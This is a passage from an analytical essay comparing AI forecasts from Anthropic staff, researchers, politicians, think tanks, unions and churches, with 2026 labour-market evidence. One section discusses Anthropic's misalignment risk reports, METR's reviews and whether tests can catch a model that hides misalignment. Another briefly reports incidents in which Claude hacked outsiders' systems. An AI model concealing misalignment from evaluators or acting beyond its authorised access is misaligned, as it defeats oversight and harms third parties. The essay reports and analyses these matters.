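- When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the 39% had risen to 44%.

None of this comes close to closing the gap. On average, employed members of the public expected AI to be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. When Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median implied growth for 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. The staff's median is above the 15.4% peak in the company's extreme scenario.

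The staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now, so inside knowledge of its current abilities probably explains little of the difference between them, though some staff may see systems that the public can't. Direct experience may explain more, because the staff build the models and use them every day. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said that a task takes them a quarter of the usual time or less. According to Park, beliefs about time savings contributed most to the difference in implied growth. Many of the staff write software, which AI does especially well, so they may expect too much of it in other kinds of work.

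Self-selection could produce the same gap even if nobody learned anything at Anthropic, since people who think AI progress is about to stall have little reason to join an AI company. If Anthropic asked recruits the same questions in their first week, their answers would show how much of the gap existed before they joined.

The company's commercial interest fits the results less well. It could make employees optimistic about their product's future abilities, but it gives them no obvious reason to expect the product to do harm. DoNews' *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026), an automatically generated news summary, reports that staff expected US unemployment above 12% in 2030, while the public expected 8%. The staff's figure is within Amodei's range. Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that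 the link was about equally strong. The groups therefore seem to agree on how automation affects jobs but disagree on how much automation is coming.

### AI researchers outside the companies

Anthropic's staff are a small and unusual part of the AI research field. A survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London covers a much broader part, with 77% of its respondents at universities or research organisations. The researchers emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey, but the responses they analysed came from 4.3% of those invited. The paper appeared in March 2026, but the survey ran in June and July 2024, before two years of rapid progress.

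The survey measured attitudes rather than forecasts, so it doesn't establish whether university researchers would have agreed with the 91%. Of the researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier poll. 51% of the researchers agreed that AGI was inevitable, and 24% disagreed.

A rough comparison within the survey suggests that researchers' concern about hype varied more with their beliefs about AGI than with their type of employer. Hype was the main worry of 10% of those who did not think AGI inevitable and 2% of those who did, a wider gap than the three points between researchers in firms and the others. Researchers in firms were also slightly more likely to worry most about jobs (9% against 7%), while almost none named the environment, compared with 2% of researchers at universities and research organisations.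 Views on training data hardly differed, although companies have a great deal of money at stake. In industry, 43% said that AI companies should need explicit permission from creators to train on their work, against 47% in academia.

### Anthropic's rating of its own models

Anthropic's leaders sound alarmed about what AI may do to society, but the company's assessments of its current models are much less alarming. The assessments cover misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering the company's models as of 15 July, raised the rating for misalignment to "low".

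Anthropic bases its case on eight claims. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in general and that the company doesn't know about. Another is that the company would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment existed. The low risk rating therefore depends heavily on such misalignment being absent. Anthropic's evidence for its absence includes experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. This evidence is only as reliable as the company's ability to catch a model that hides its behaviour. For that reason, the first claim is that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities".

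Two people can read the same clean test results and reach very different conclusions because they disagree about how well models can hide misalignment. Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the company's tests then find nothing. If the tests would catch such a model nine times in ten, the probability falls to about 1%. If they would catch it only two times in ten, it falls to about 8%.

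METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged the report's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

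The difference in reasons affects whether the risk is likely to stay low. If it is low because of good training and monitoring, it may stay low as long as they improve along with the models, but each more capable model weakens the case for a low rating that rests on limited ability. METR's agreement with the rating in July is therefore little evidence about whether the next model should get the same one.

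Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight." They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the company had chosen all the evidence they saw. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions.

In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a model automating research and development was "very low", but rejected the company's argument for that rating. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, among other things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that favoured its conclusion. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

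For the August report, METR had far more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. That explanation is plausible, but the redactions mean that the public can't fully check the reasoning and has to rely on METR's judgment.

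Anthropic's rating is also vague. "Low" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in ten thousand, and a year without a catastrophe would be consistent with either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains more broadly that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic could make its rating easier to test by adding a probability and stating in advance which observations would raise it.

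### Why a company might warn or reassure

People who distrust AI companies give several, sometimes conflicting, explanations for what the companies publish. These explanations are easier to compare by looking at what each one predicts.

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm as advertising | Warnings stress how powerful the product is and grow louder when the company needs investors | Staff privately share the fear, or the warnings drive customers away |
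| Alarm as a bid for regulation | The company supports rules that hurt its rivals more than itself | It supports rules that bind it just as tightly |
| Reassurance to protect sales | The company rates its current products as safe and plays down bad news | It raises its own risk ratings or reveals its own failures |
| Sincere belief | Private and public views match, and the company accepts real costs | Its concern disappears when acting on it becomes expensive |

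The advertising explanation accounts for why a company would talk about its technology's power, but the staff survey counts against the idea that Amodei says things his company doesn't believe. The timing of his warnings also fits that explanation poorly. Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing by late October 2026, yet Amodei softened his warning in May before hardening it in June. McCrory's essay would be odd advertising, since McCrory used it to tell investors that AI was not yet replacing workers on a noticeable scale, though it might still have reassured customers and politicians.

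Huang's criticism in Paris resembled the regulation account. He suggested that Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Anthropic's lobbying is mixed evidence for that account. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety. Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had backed SB 53, a Californian AI safety law that also applies to Anthropic, and had argued for a stronger version. Calvin pointed to a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of state law and, in his view, make it very hard for the government to block an AI company's systems. Neither a wish to burden rivals nor a wish for strict rules would, by itself, explain both positions. Anthropic also supports export controls on advanced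 chips, which hold back its Chinese competitors and cost Nvidia sales, so Huang has an interest in this argument too.

Some of Anthropic's conduct fits the reassurance account well. After incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders' systems, the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. But the company also raised its rating of misalignment risk and, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), disclosed that a gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A company concerned only with sales would have had good reason to keep quiet about both.

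As evidence of sincerity, Amodei lists costly decisions, including strict filters on biological questions, a delayed model release and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly but thinks that other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Calvin points instead to $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Anthropic's removal of its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and that the company needed the flexibility.

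Anthropic's warnings probably owe more to sincere belief than to advertising, but that belief can't be cleanly separated from the company's commercial interest. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top" and argues that a careful company has far more influence over the industry if it is among the leaders. Someone who believes this will see almost anything that helps Anthropic grow as also helping safety, so an outsider can't tell from the company's growth which aim came first. The two aims would conflict if Anthropic's own tests showed a high risk from a model that was earning it a great deal of money. Because the company has dropped its unilateral commitment to stop, publishing a high risk rating would now do less damage to its business, but the rating would also require less action from it.

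## Job-loss forecasts from politicians, think tanks and unions

In *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), the minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee quoted Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs and added their own, much larger estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs within ten years. They work for Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent who leads the committee's Democratic side. Three months later, the White House Council of Economic Advisers gave no job-loss figure in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) and argued that disruptive technologies have usually led to more employment in the end.

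The two claims are hard to compare because "job loss" has several meanings. In a May webinar, economists at the Economic Policy Institute (2026), a think tank close to the unions, separated three worries: that total employment will fall, that many people will have to change jobs, and that those who do will end up with lower pay. If a bank cuts 1,000 call-centre jobs and hospitals hire 1,000 more people, the gross loss is 1,000 jobs and the net loss is zero, although the former bank workers may earn less. Sanders's staff estimated a gross loss, while the Council was mostly writing about net employment.

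### The Senate staff's chatbot estimate

The staff took 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from O*NET, a Labor Department database. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether AI, robots and other machines would be able to do each task in the next ten years. The four possible answers were that machines could do none of the task, do it with a person involved, do part of it, or do all of it.

The staff gave an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental ones and combined the ratings into a score. They converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced and multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023. This gave 89% of fast-food and counter workers, or 3.3 million jobs, and 40% of registered nurses, or 1.3 million. The total across all occupations was 97 million, more than six in ten US jobs.

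Converting tasks to jobs is the weakest step, and the staff gave no formula for it. If AI can do half of an accountant's tasks, a firm might dismiss half of its accountants, take on more clients, or decide that the AI costs too much. The staff's method in effect allows only for the first outcome.

The staff's estimate includes only exposure, the first input in the productivity formula that Acemoglu and others used. The next input is the share of exposed tasks for which AI is profitable. Applying it would cut the staff's total to roughly 22 million with Acemoglu's value or 49 million with Aghion and Bunel's. Both values are based on computer-vision data, so these figures are illustrations and not better forecasts.

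A language model also has no special knowledge of the labour market of 2035. Eloundou and colleagues, whose work the staff built on, had both people and a model rate tasks, but the staff don't describe any such check by people. The staff's question covered much more than language models. About half of the 32 million jobs forecast to be lost in the 20 hardest-hit occupations consist mainly of physical work, such as stocking shelves, cleaning, nursing and driving trucks. The total therefore depends heavily on progress in robotics, whereas Amodei's forecast was about office jobs.

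The staff acknowledged some of these limits. They wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and presented the number as one possible future, in which companies push hard to replace workers. The forecast is therefore conditional, and they didn't estimate how likely companies are to do this. Sanders was less cautious and feared that the figure "may be an underestimate", according to Information for Practice's *Sanders warns AI could kill nearly 100 million US jobs* (2025).

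In one supporting citation, the staff wrongly wrote that Goldman Sachs had predicted the loss of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide. That number was the bank's count of jobs exposed to AI.

### The White House paper

The Council of Economic Advisers, whose members the president appoints, called the evidence so far on AI and employment mixed. One study it cited found falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, others found no link between exposure and unemployment, and another found job growth in some exposed sectors. US unemployment was 4.4% in December 2025.

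The Council based its outlook for jobs partly on the Jevons paradox, which Amodei has also invoked. It said AI would raise employment in this way only if it made workers much more productive, the savings lowered prices, and demand then grew faster than the labour needed for each unit fell. It gave examples from coal, lighting and road traffic, and suggested that something similar may be happening with radiologists, whose employment is at a historic high despite predictions that AI would replace them.

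Another example from the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. Farming accounted for 43% of US employment in 1860 and 1.2% in 2015. Farms became far more productive, but demand for food didn't grow enough to keep everyone in farm work. The Council used these figures to show that new occupations appear as old ones shrink. That is reassuring about the long run, but the change took 155 years, and the Council did not say what would happen if AI took over as many occupations in ten years.

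The Council also left AGI largely outside its analysis. It acknowledged that AI could break the historical pattern if it came to work as independently as people do, and it named five companies trying to build AGI or something more capable. Its reassurance therefore also depends on an assumption about what AI will be able to do. Sanders's staff assumed that AI and robots would be able to do most work within ten years, and the Council assumed they would not. Much of the disagreement comes from this difference, and neither side gave a probability for its assumption.

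The paper's section on growth contains a mistake that favours the administration. The Council listed estimates of AI's effect on GDP that ranged from about 1% to more than 45%. It then wrote that AI investment had raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates". But the low estimates, including Acemoglu's, are of AI's effect on the economy once firms use it, whereas building a data centre adds to GDP even if it never makes another firm more productive. The Council acknowledges in a footnote that the 1.3% comes before any productivity gains.

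Sanders's staff also made an error that suited their case: they counted jobs that Goldman Sachs had described as exposed to AI as jobs that would be lost. Two errors don't establish a motive, but people tend to check convenient numbers less carefully.

### Think tanks of the right and centre

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) is a think tank known for supporting free markets. Private donations provide most of its funding, and Rinehart (2026) described it as nonpartisan in testimony to the Senate. In *AI and Jobs*, an article for AEI, Pethokoukis (2026) forecast disruption within the kind of "dynamic, churning labor market" that workers already know.

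AEI cited Goldman Sachs, whose economists expect AI to displace about 6–7% of US jobs over the whole period in which firms adopt it. That is around ten million jobs, roughly a tenth of the Senate staff's figure. The bank also estimated that AI could eventually automate tasks that make up about a quarter of US work hours. The Senate staff's method leaves out the step between those two estimates, from tasks that AI could automate to jobs that it would displace. The Senate staff also cited Goldman Sachs, and each side chose the number that fitted its argument.

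One AEI article suggests that if AI makes people very rich, employment may shrink because many will choose to work part-time or not at all. Sanders's staff instead want a law that would set a 32-hour week with no loss of pay.

The America First Policy Institute, which supports President Trump's agenda, subtitled its paper *AI and the Labor Market* "American Workers Are Winning the AI Era". The institute found no evidence that AI had harmed wages or net employment so far, but it was more cautious about the future than the subtitle suggests, calling the effect on unemployment "difficult to predict".

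Researchers at Brookings, a large donor-funded think tank usually placed in the centre or centre-left, have also avoided a headline number. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports changes in the labour market after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and its full title ends with "for now". Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* forecasts uneven effects and recommends targeted policies that can change with the evidence. The forecast of uneven effects is plausible but hard to prove wrong, since almost any technology affects some occupations more than others.

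The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours new technology, disputed a more precise forecast in *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a moderate Democrat, had predicted that AI would lead to an unemployment rate of 30% to 35%. ITIF pointed out that unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in December 2025, not the 9% Warner had used as his starting point. It added that the highest rate in 35 years was 13.4%, reached only in the pandemic. This second argument is weaker, because people who expect very high unemployment do so because they think AI differs from anything in those 35 years.

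### Unions and their economists

The AFL-CIO is the largest US federation of unions and represents nearly 15 million people, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). In its main document on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the federation demands a say for workers when companies develop and introduce AI, contracts that protect workers, and rules that the authorities enforce. It repeated AI leaders' warnings about job losses but made no estimate of its own. Bloomberg Law's *Unions Must Be at Forefront of AI Battle, AFL-CIO President Says* (2023) reported on an AFL-CIO poll of workers, but such a poll measures what workers fear, not how many will lose their jobs.

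European unions have taken a similar approach. In December 2022, the European Trade Union Confederation, which brings together national federations, called for an EU directive on algorithmic systems at work but did not forecast how many jobs would be lost or when.

Liz Shuler, who leads the federation, calls unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime", according to National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. The Economic Policy Institute's *Board of Directors* lists Shuler as chair and the presidents of several large unions as members. Unions provided 12% of the institute's money in 2024 and foundations provided 78%, according to its *Describing EPI*.

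Economists at the Economic Policy Institute do not expect AI to cause mass unemployment, although someone who knew only the institute's board and funding might expect them to forecast it. Asked in the May 2026 webinar how alarmed they were about AI and the labour market, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer answered "pretty low". Until someone shows otherwise, they regard AI as another technological shock of a familiar kind. An earlier report, *Federal AI legislation* (Oakford, Bivens and McNicholas 2024), reviewed AI's likely effects, and the institute's press release on it called mass joblessness "highly unlikely".

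The institute's reasons come from an old argument on the left. Its founders wanted to challenge the view that technology explains rising wage inequality, and instead blamed political decisions, such as those that weakened unions and kept the minimum wage low. If AI were about to destroy most jobs, technology would become the main problem. In the Economic Policy Institute's *The pressing threat to workers isn’t AI, it’s unbalanced employer power*, Bivens said that blaming technology "conveniently" diverts attention from policy failures. Ideology may therefore have lowered the institute's forecast, as it may have raised the one from Sanders's staff.

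Shuler's two roles conflict less than they seem to, because a union leader can see AI as a threat to pay, privacy and safety even if total employment doesn't fall. The Economic Policy Institute's *New report explains how policymakers can empower workers* also warns of discrimination and unsafe conditions where employers use AI.

### Does the left forecast losses and the right gains?

| Institution | Money or members | Jobs that AI will remove | Basis | Policy |
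|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff, October 2025 | Public money; staff of Sanders | 97 million in ten years, gross | A chatbot's ratings of tasks | 32-hour week, robot tax, stronger unions |
| Council of Economic Advisers, January 2026 | Public money; advisers to Trump | No number; more jobs likely in the long run | Past technologies, Jevons paradox | Deregulation, infrastructure, exports |
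| AEI | Mainly donations | 6–7% over the adoption period, from Goldman Sachs | A bank's model | Growth, with help for displaced workers |
| Brookings, 2026 | Mainly donations | No number; uneven effects | Labour-market data | Targeted, adaptable programmes |
| Economic Policy Institute, May 2026 | 78% foundations, 12% unions | No number; low alarm | Past technologies, employment data | Stronger unions and social insurance, low unemployment |
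| AFL-CIO, October 2025 | Nearly 15 million workers | No forecast | Demands | Bargaining rights and enforceable rules |

The simple prediction is about half right. The right-wing institutions in this group all either expect AI to leave most people in work or decline to forecast, but the left-wing ones disagree with each other. The largest job-loss estimate and one of the least alarming assessments both come from union supporters who blame employers for low pay.

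There are more exceptions. The Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to moderate Democrats, published an article calling Amodei's scenario "highly unlikely". Elon Musk, who worked for the Trump administration in 2025, has said that "probably none of us will have a job". He expects the result to be abundance, and because he sells AI and robots, his forecast may owe more to business than to politics. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser and a critic of the technology industry, sells neither, and he told Axios in May 2025 that AI would wipe out many entry-level office jobs for people under 30.

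These forecasts follow profession more closely than party. Most of the economists, whether they work for a union-backed institute, a free-market one or the White House, doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment soon. The people who forecast it are mostly politicians, political staff and company executives. This matches the effect of professional training on growth forecasts, since economists learn to look for new demand and new occupations when machines take over a task. But economists can share a mistake, and at least some of them take much faster change seriously, as Korinek's "extreme" growth scenario shows.

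Being in government may also matter. Voters would blame Trump for high unemployment, which gives the Council a reason to reassure them, whereas Sanders and Warner are in opposition. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) placed the Senate estimate in a Democratic campaign over how to regulate AI. If Democratic advisers become reassuring and Republican senators alarmed when the presidency next changes parties, office would be a better explanation than ideology.

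The evidence in this section comes from about a dozen institutions and individuals, chosen because their views are well known. It leaves out think tanks that publish nothing on AI and jobs, and dramatic forecasts attract more attention than noncommittal ones. The most prominent forecasts on each side may therefore be unusual even among people who share the forecaster's politics.

### Ideology predicts the policy better

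Sanders's staff and the Economic Policy Institute make very different forecasts but recommend similar policies. Both want stronger unions, better support for people without work and a tax on the technology. The staff propose a "robot tax" on large corporations, and the institute's economists suggest a "token tax", which would slow the use of AI models by charging for the units of text they process.

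The institute and AEI show the reverse pattern, as neither expects mass unemployment but they favour different policies. The institute wants to shift power from employers to workers, while an AEI article emphasises productivity and proposes programmes for people who lose their jobs. An institution's politics would help someone guess its policies much more than its forecast.

Many of the policies are also older than the forecasts. Sanders's staff recommend a ban on companies buying back their own shares, pensions for all workers and paid sick leave, none of which depends on AI. They cite an analysis of Sanders's tax proposals from 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, for the revenue from ending a tax break on equipment. The AI forecast gave the staff a new argument for an existing programme. The White House likewise presents deregulation and new energy and computing infrastructure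 as ways to win the AI race, but it would have other reasons to want both.

A shorter working week could be a good idea whether AI removes 97 million jobs or none. But if a forecaster would recommend a policy in either case, recommending it is no evidence that the forecaster believes the number.

Asking forecasters what they would do if they were wrong gives a better idea of how much the forecast matters to them. When asked this in a webinar, the Economic Policy Institute's economists replied that if AI caused unprecedented job losses, the gains would go to the owners of AI and of the businesses it enriched, so the country would have to redistribute ownership. Sanders's staff want large companies to give workers at least 20% of their stock now. Both would redistribute ownership, but the more pessimistic forecast leads to a more drastic policy sooner.

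Some policies attract support across the political range, including collecting data that could settle disagreements over the forecasts. The America First Policy Institute wants better federal tracking of AI's effects on work, and Sanders's staff want companies to report when automation causes layoffs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) looked for measures that would make sense under each of the main forecasts, and chose better data, practical training and pilots of wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. The Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* starts from the same uncertainty but calls for a stronger social safety net as well as experiments.

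Regulation divides them much more sharply. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reports that union leaders objected when Trump asked Congress to overturn state AI rules and speed up permits for data centres. In April, Ryan's *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says* (2026) reported that Shuler intended to make limits on AI an issue in the midterm elections. Both sides could hold these positions without a job-loss forecast.

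### The evidence from 2026

National data showed no large loss of jobs by autumn 2026. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. The mix of occupations had not clearly changed with AI's arrival either.

Young workers are the main exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. This figure compares two groups, so it doesn't mean that employers dismissed 19% of these workers. If employment grows from 100 to 105 in one group and falls from 100 to 85 in the other, the gap is 19%, and the fall could come from reduced hiring alone. Brynjolfsson does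 not expect the effect to spread to everyone soon, and Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) quotes him as seeing "no sign of economy-wide job destruction".

French data fit the Stanford finding fairly well. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Canadian data fit it less well. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reported that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

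Elise Gould and Joe Fast of the Economic Policy Institute made a similar argument about the United States in May 2026. On a scale of AI exposure where the average occupation scores zero, young college graduates scored 1.00 and young workers without a degree scored −0.61. Unemployment had risen by similar amounts in both groups, so Gould and Fast concluded that AI was unlikely to be the main cause and blamed a fall in hiring across all industries. The comparison is useful but rough, because AI could be hurting graduates while something else, such as a shortage of building work, hurts young people without degrees.

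AEI's *The AI Jobs ‘Bloodbath’ That Keeps Getting Postponed* (2026) also attributes weak hiring to causes other than AI, citing Moody's Analytics, which blamed immigration restrictions, tariffs, government budget cuts and business uncertainty. The first three are policies of a Republican administration, so the article is hard to dismiss as partisan, although a free-market institute has its own reasons to dislike tariffs.

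Differences in data explain some of the disagreement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a payroll company that covers a very large number of workers. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used a public survey and found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations. Brookings points out that the survey's sample is much smaller, which makes it hard to study a narrow age group. The survey could easily miss a problem confined to people in their early twenties. The payroll records cover only firms that use ADP.

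Timing is a further difficulty. Brookings also cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements had fallen more in exposed occupations but that the decline began in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), concludes that AI has probably had a small effect on total employment but may be partly responsible for the difficult job market for new graduates. That seems a fair reading of the evidence.

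Politicians have sometimes used weaker evidence. A report on AI and jobs from the office of Rep. Foushee (2025), a House Democrat, lists 153,074 job cuts announced in October 2025. Those cuts had many causes, and economists at the Economic Policy Institute suspect that some employers are "AI-washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

The 2026 evidence counts against the Senate staff's estimate if it assumed steady losses. At that pace, nearly ten million jobs would have disappeared in the first year, but unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, slightly lower than in December. The staff gave no timetable within the decade, however, so most of the losses could still come later. The evidence is also a weak test of Goldman Sachs's 6–7% estimate. Spread over ten years, that would mean losing about a million jobs a year in an economy with more than 150 million, and ordinary hiring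 elsewhere could hide a loss of that size.

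## What churches and other religious bodies say AI will do

Religious bodies have published a good deal about AI but, like the AFL-CIO, they seldom make forecasts that events could prove wrong. They tend to mix predictions with moral judgments and requests to governments, often within a few lines. The passage on jobs in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note that two Vatican departments wrote and Pope Francis approved, is typical. The note says that AI is already eliminating the need for some human work, and predicts that as AI grows more powerful, human labour "may lose its value in the economic realm". It also makes the moral judgment that human lives are valuable whatever they produce. Two paragraphs later, it asks the international community to make job security and just wages a high priority. If labour keeps its value, the prediction will have failed, but the moral judgment and the request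 will be unaffected.

### Predictions, moral judgments and requests

The Southern Baptist Convention, a conservative denomination and the largest Protestant one in the United States, passed *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* in June 2023. The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI* (2023) reports that a spokesperson for the Convention's policy arm called it the first national denomination to pass a definitive statement on the ethics of AI. The statement predicts that new technologies will increasingly do tasks once reserved for people and surpass human ability "in particular ways". This was a very safe prediction, since a computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997. The statement also declares that no technology "will ever be able to usurp the sovereignty and power of God", which is worded as a forecast but which no event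 could disprove to a believer.

In May 2025 a group of mostly evangelical leaders wrote to President Trump about AI. The leaders took their predictions from the technology industry, citing Bill Gates on mass unemployment, and Elon Musk and hundreds of AI researchers and executives on the possibility of massive human suffering. They asked Trump for an advisory council that would include people of faith. Their letter appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025).

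The International Islamic Fiqh Academy interprets Islamic law for the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, an association of mainly Muslim states. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rules that AI is permissible by default if it meets six conditions, such as having a lawful purpose and not threatening security. The resolution contains no forecast. The academy was deciding what believers may do, so it had little need to predict AI's effects.

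| Body | Predictions | Moral judgments | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vatican, January 2025 | Control over AI may diminish; labour may lose its economic value; "polarization and conflict will only grow" | No machine should choose to kill a person; doctors must not delegate treatment decisions to AI | Ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons; regulate fake media and surveillance |
| Southern Baptist Convention, June 2023 | AI will do more human tasks and surpass people at some | Human worth does not depend on what people contribute | Develop, regulate and use AI with "the utmost care" |
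| Evangelical leaders, May 2025 | Mass unemployment and possibly massive suffering, both on the word of others | The US must win the AI race, but not at any cost | An advisory council |
| International Islamic Fiqh Academy, May 2025 | None | AI is permissible under six conditions | Further study, including of legal personality for AI |

None of these predictions carries a date or a probability.

Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers in the Industrial Revolution (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The US Conference of Catholic Bishops quotes a sentence in which Leo XIV describes human dignity as "threatened by new forms of dehumanization" and speaks of a duty "to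 remain profoundly human". That sentence combines a claim about the present with a moral judgment, and neither is a forecast.

### Two predictions as testable questions

To make the Vatican's prediction about labour testable, one could ask forecasters for the probability that workers' pay will make up less than 50% of US national income in 2035, according to official statistics. The share is now roughly 60%, the value that Korinek and colleagues used in their growth scenarios. Anyone could look up the result in 2036.

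The Vatican predicted that labour would lose value but did not specify whether it meant relative to capital or in absolute terms. Suppose national income doubles from 100 to 200 while labour's share falls from 60% to 45%. The answer to a question about whether labour's share will fall is then yes, but workers' total pay has risen from 60 to 90, leaving them 50% better off as a group. A second question about the median wage would cover the absolute meaning.

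Both questions leave out much of what worries the Vatican, including its warnings that AI can deskill workers, put them under automated surveillance and confine them to repetitive tasks. All of these could happen while pay held steady. The prediction also covers the whole world and has no end date, so a "no" for the United States in 2035 would be evidence against it but would not refute it.

The Vatican was less guarded about fake media, predicting that as deepfakes (realistic fake images, video and audio) lead people to question everything, "polarization and conflict will only grow". If this is taken literally, a single calmer year would disprove it. A fairer test could use a survey in which Americans rate their own party and its main rival from 0 to 100, and check whether the average gap between the two ratings is at least five points wider in 2032 than in 2024.

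This version leaves out the cause. The gap might widen because of a recession or an unpopular president, and the Vatican would then get credit for its prediction about deepfakes even though they had nothing to do with the result. Two conditional forecasts would keep more of the original meaning. The first would assume that Congress requires labels on AI-generated media by 2028, and the second that it doesn't. A forecaster who expects a much wider gap without labels probably believes that fake media drives polarisation. Even this is imperfect, because a Congress that could agree on such a law would probably represent a country that was already less divided.

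The Vatican regards deliberate deception as wrong in itself and would object to deepfakes even if polarisation fell, so no survey question can replace its moral objection.

### How doctrine selects the harms

Catholics and Southern Baptists both teach that God made people in his own image, and that human worth therefore doesn't depend on ability. On this view, a machine that outperforms people doesn't lower their worth, but a society that values people by their output wrongs them. Both bodies therefore worry about how AI may change the way people see themselves, a harm that none of the economists' growth models include. The doctrine also makes forecasts of AI's abilities less important. The Vatican wrote in a footnote that even if a future AGI appeared truly intelligent, it "would still remain functional in nature".

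Doctrine also affects what counts as harm to workers. The Vatican describes work as a source of income, a path to personal growth and an essential part of social life. The wage insurance and universal basic income that Amodei proposes would replace lost pay, but someone who accepts the Vatican's view would think much of the harm remained. Economists who measure unemployment and wages would count a well-paid but pointless job as a success.

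The Vatican's other concerns also follow from its teaching. It holds that war must be a last resort, so it fears that autonomous weapons will make war easier to wage and set off an arms race. It believes people develop through relationships, and warns that children who grow up with chatbots may come to treat teachers as mere dispensers of information. It also objects to a few companies controlling most AI. This fits the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, under which decisions belong at the most local level that can handle them.

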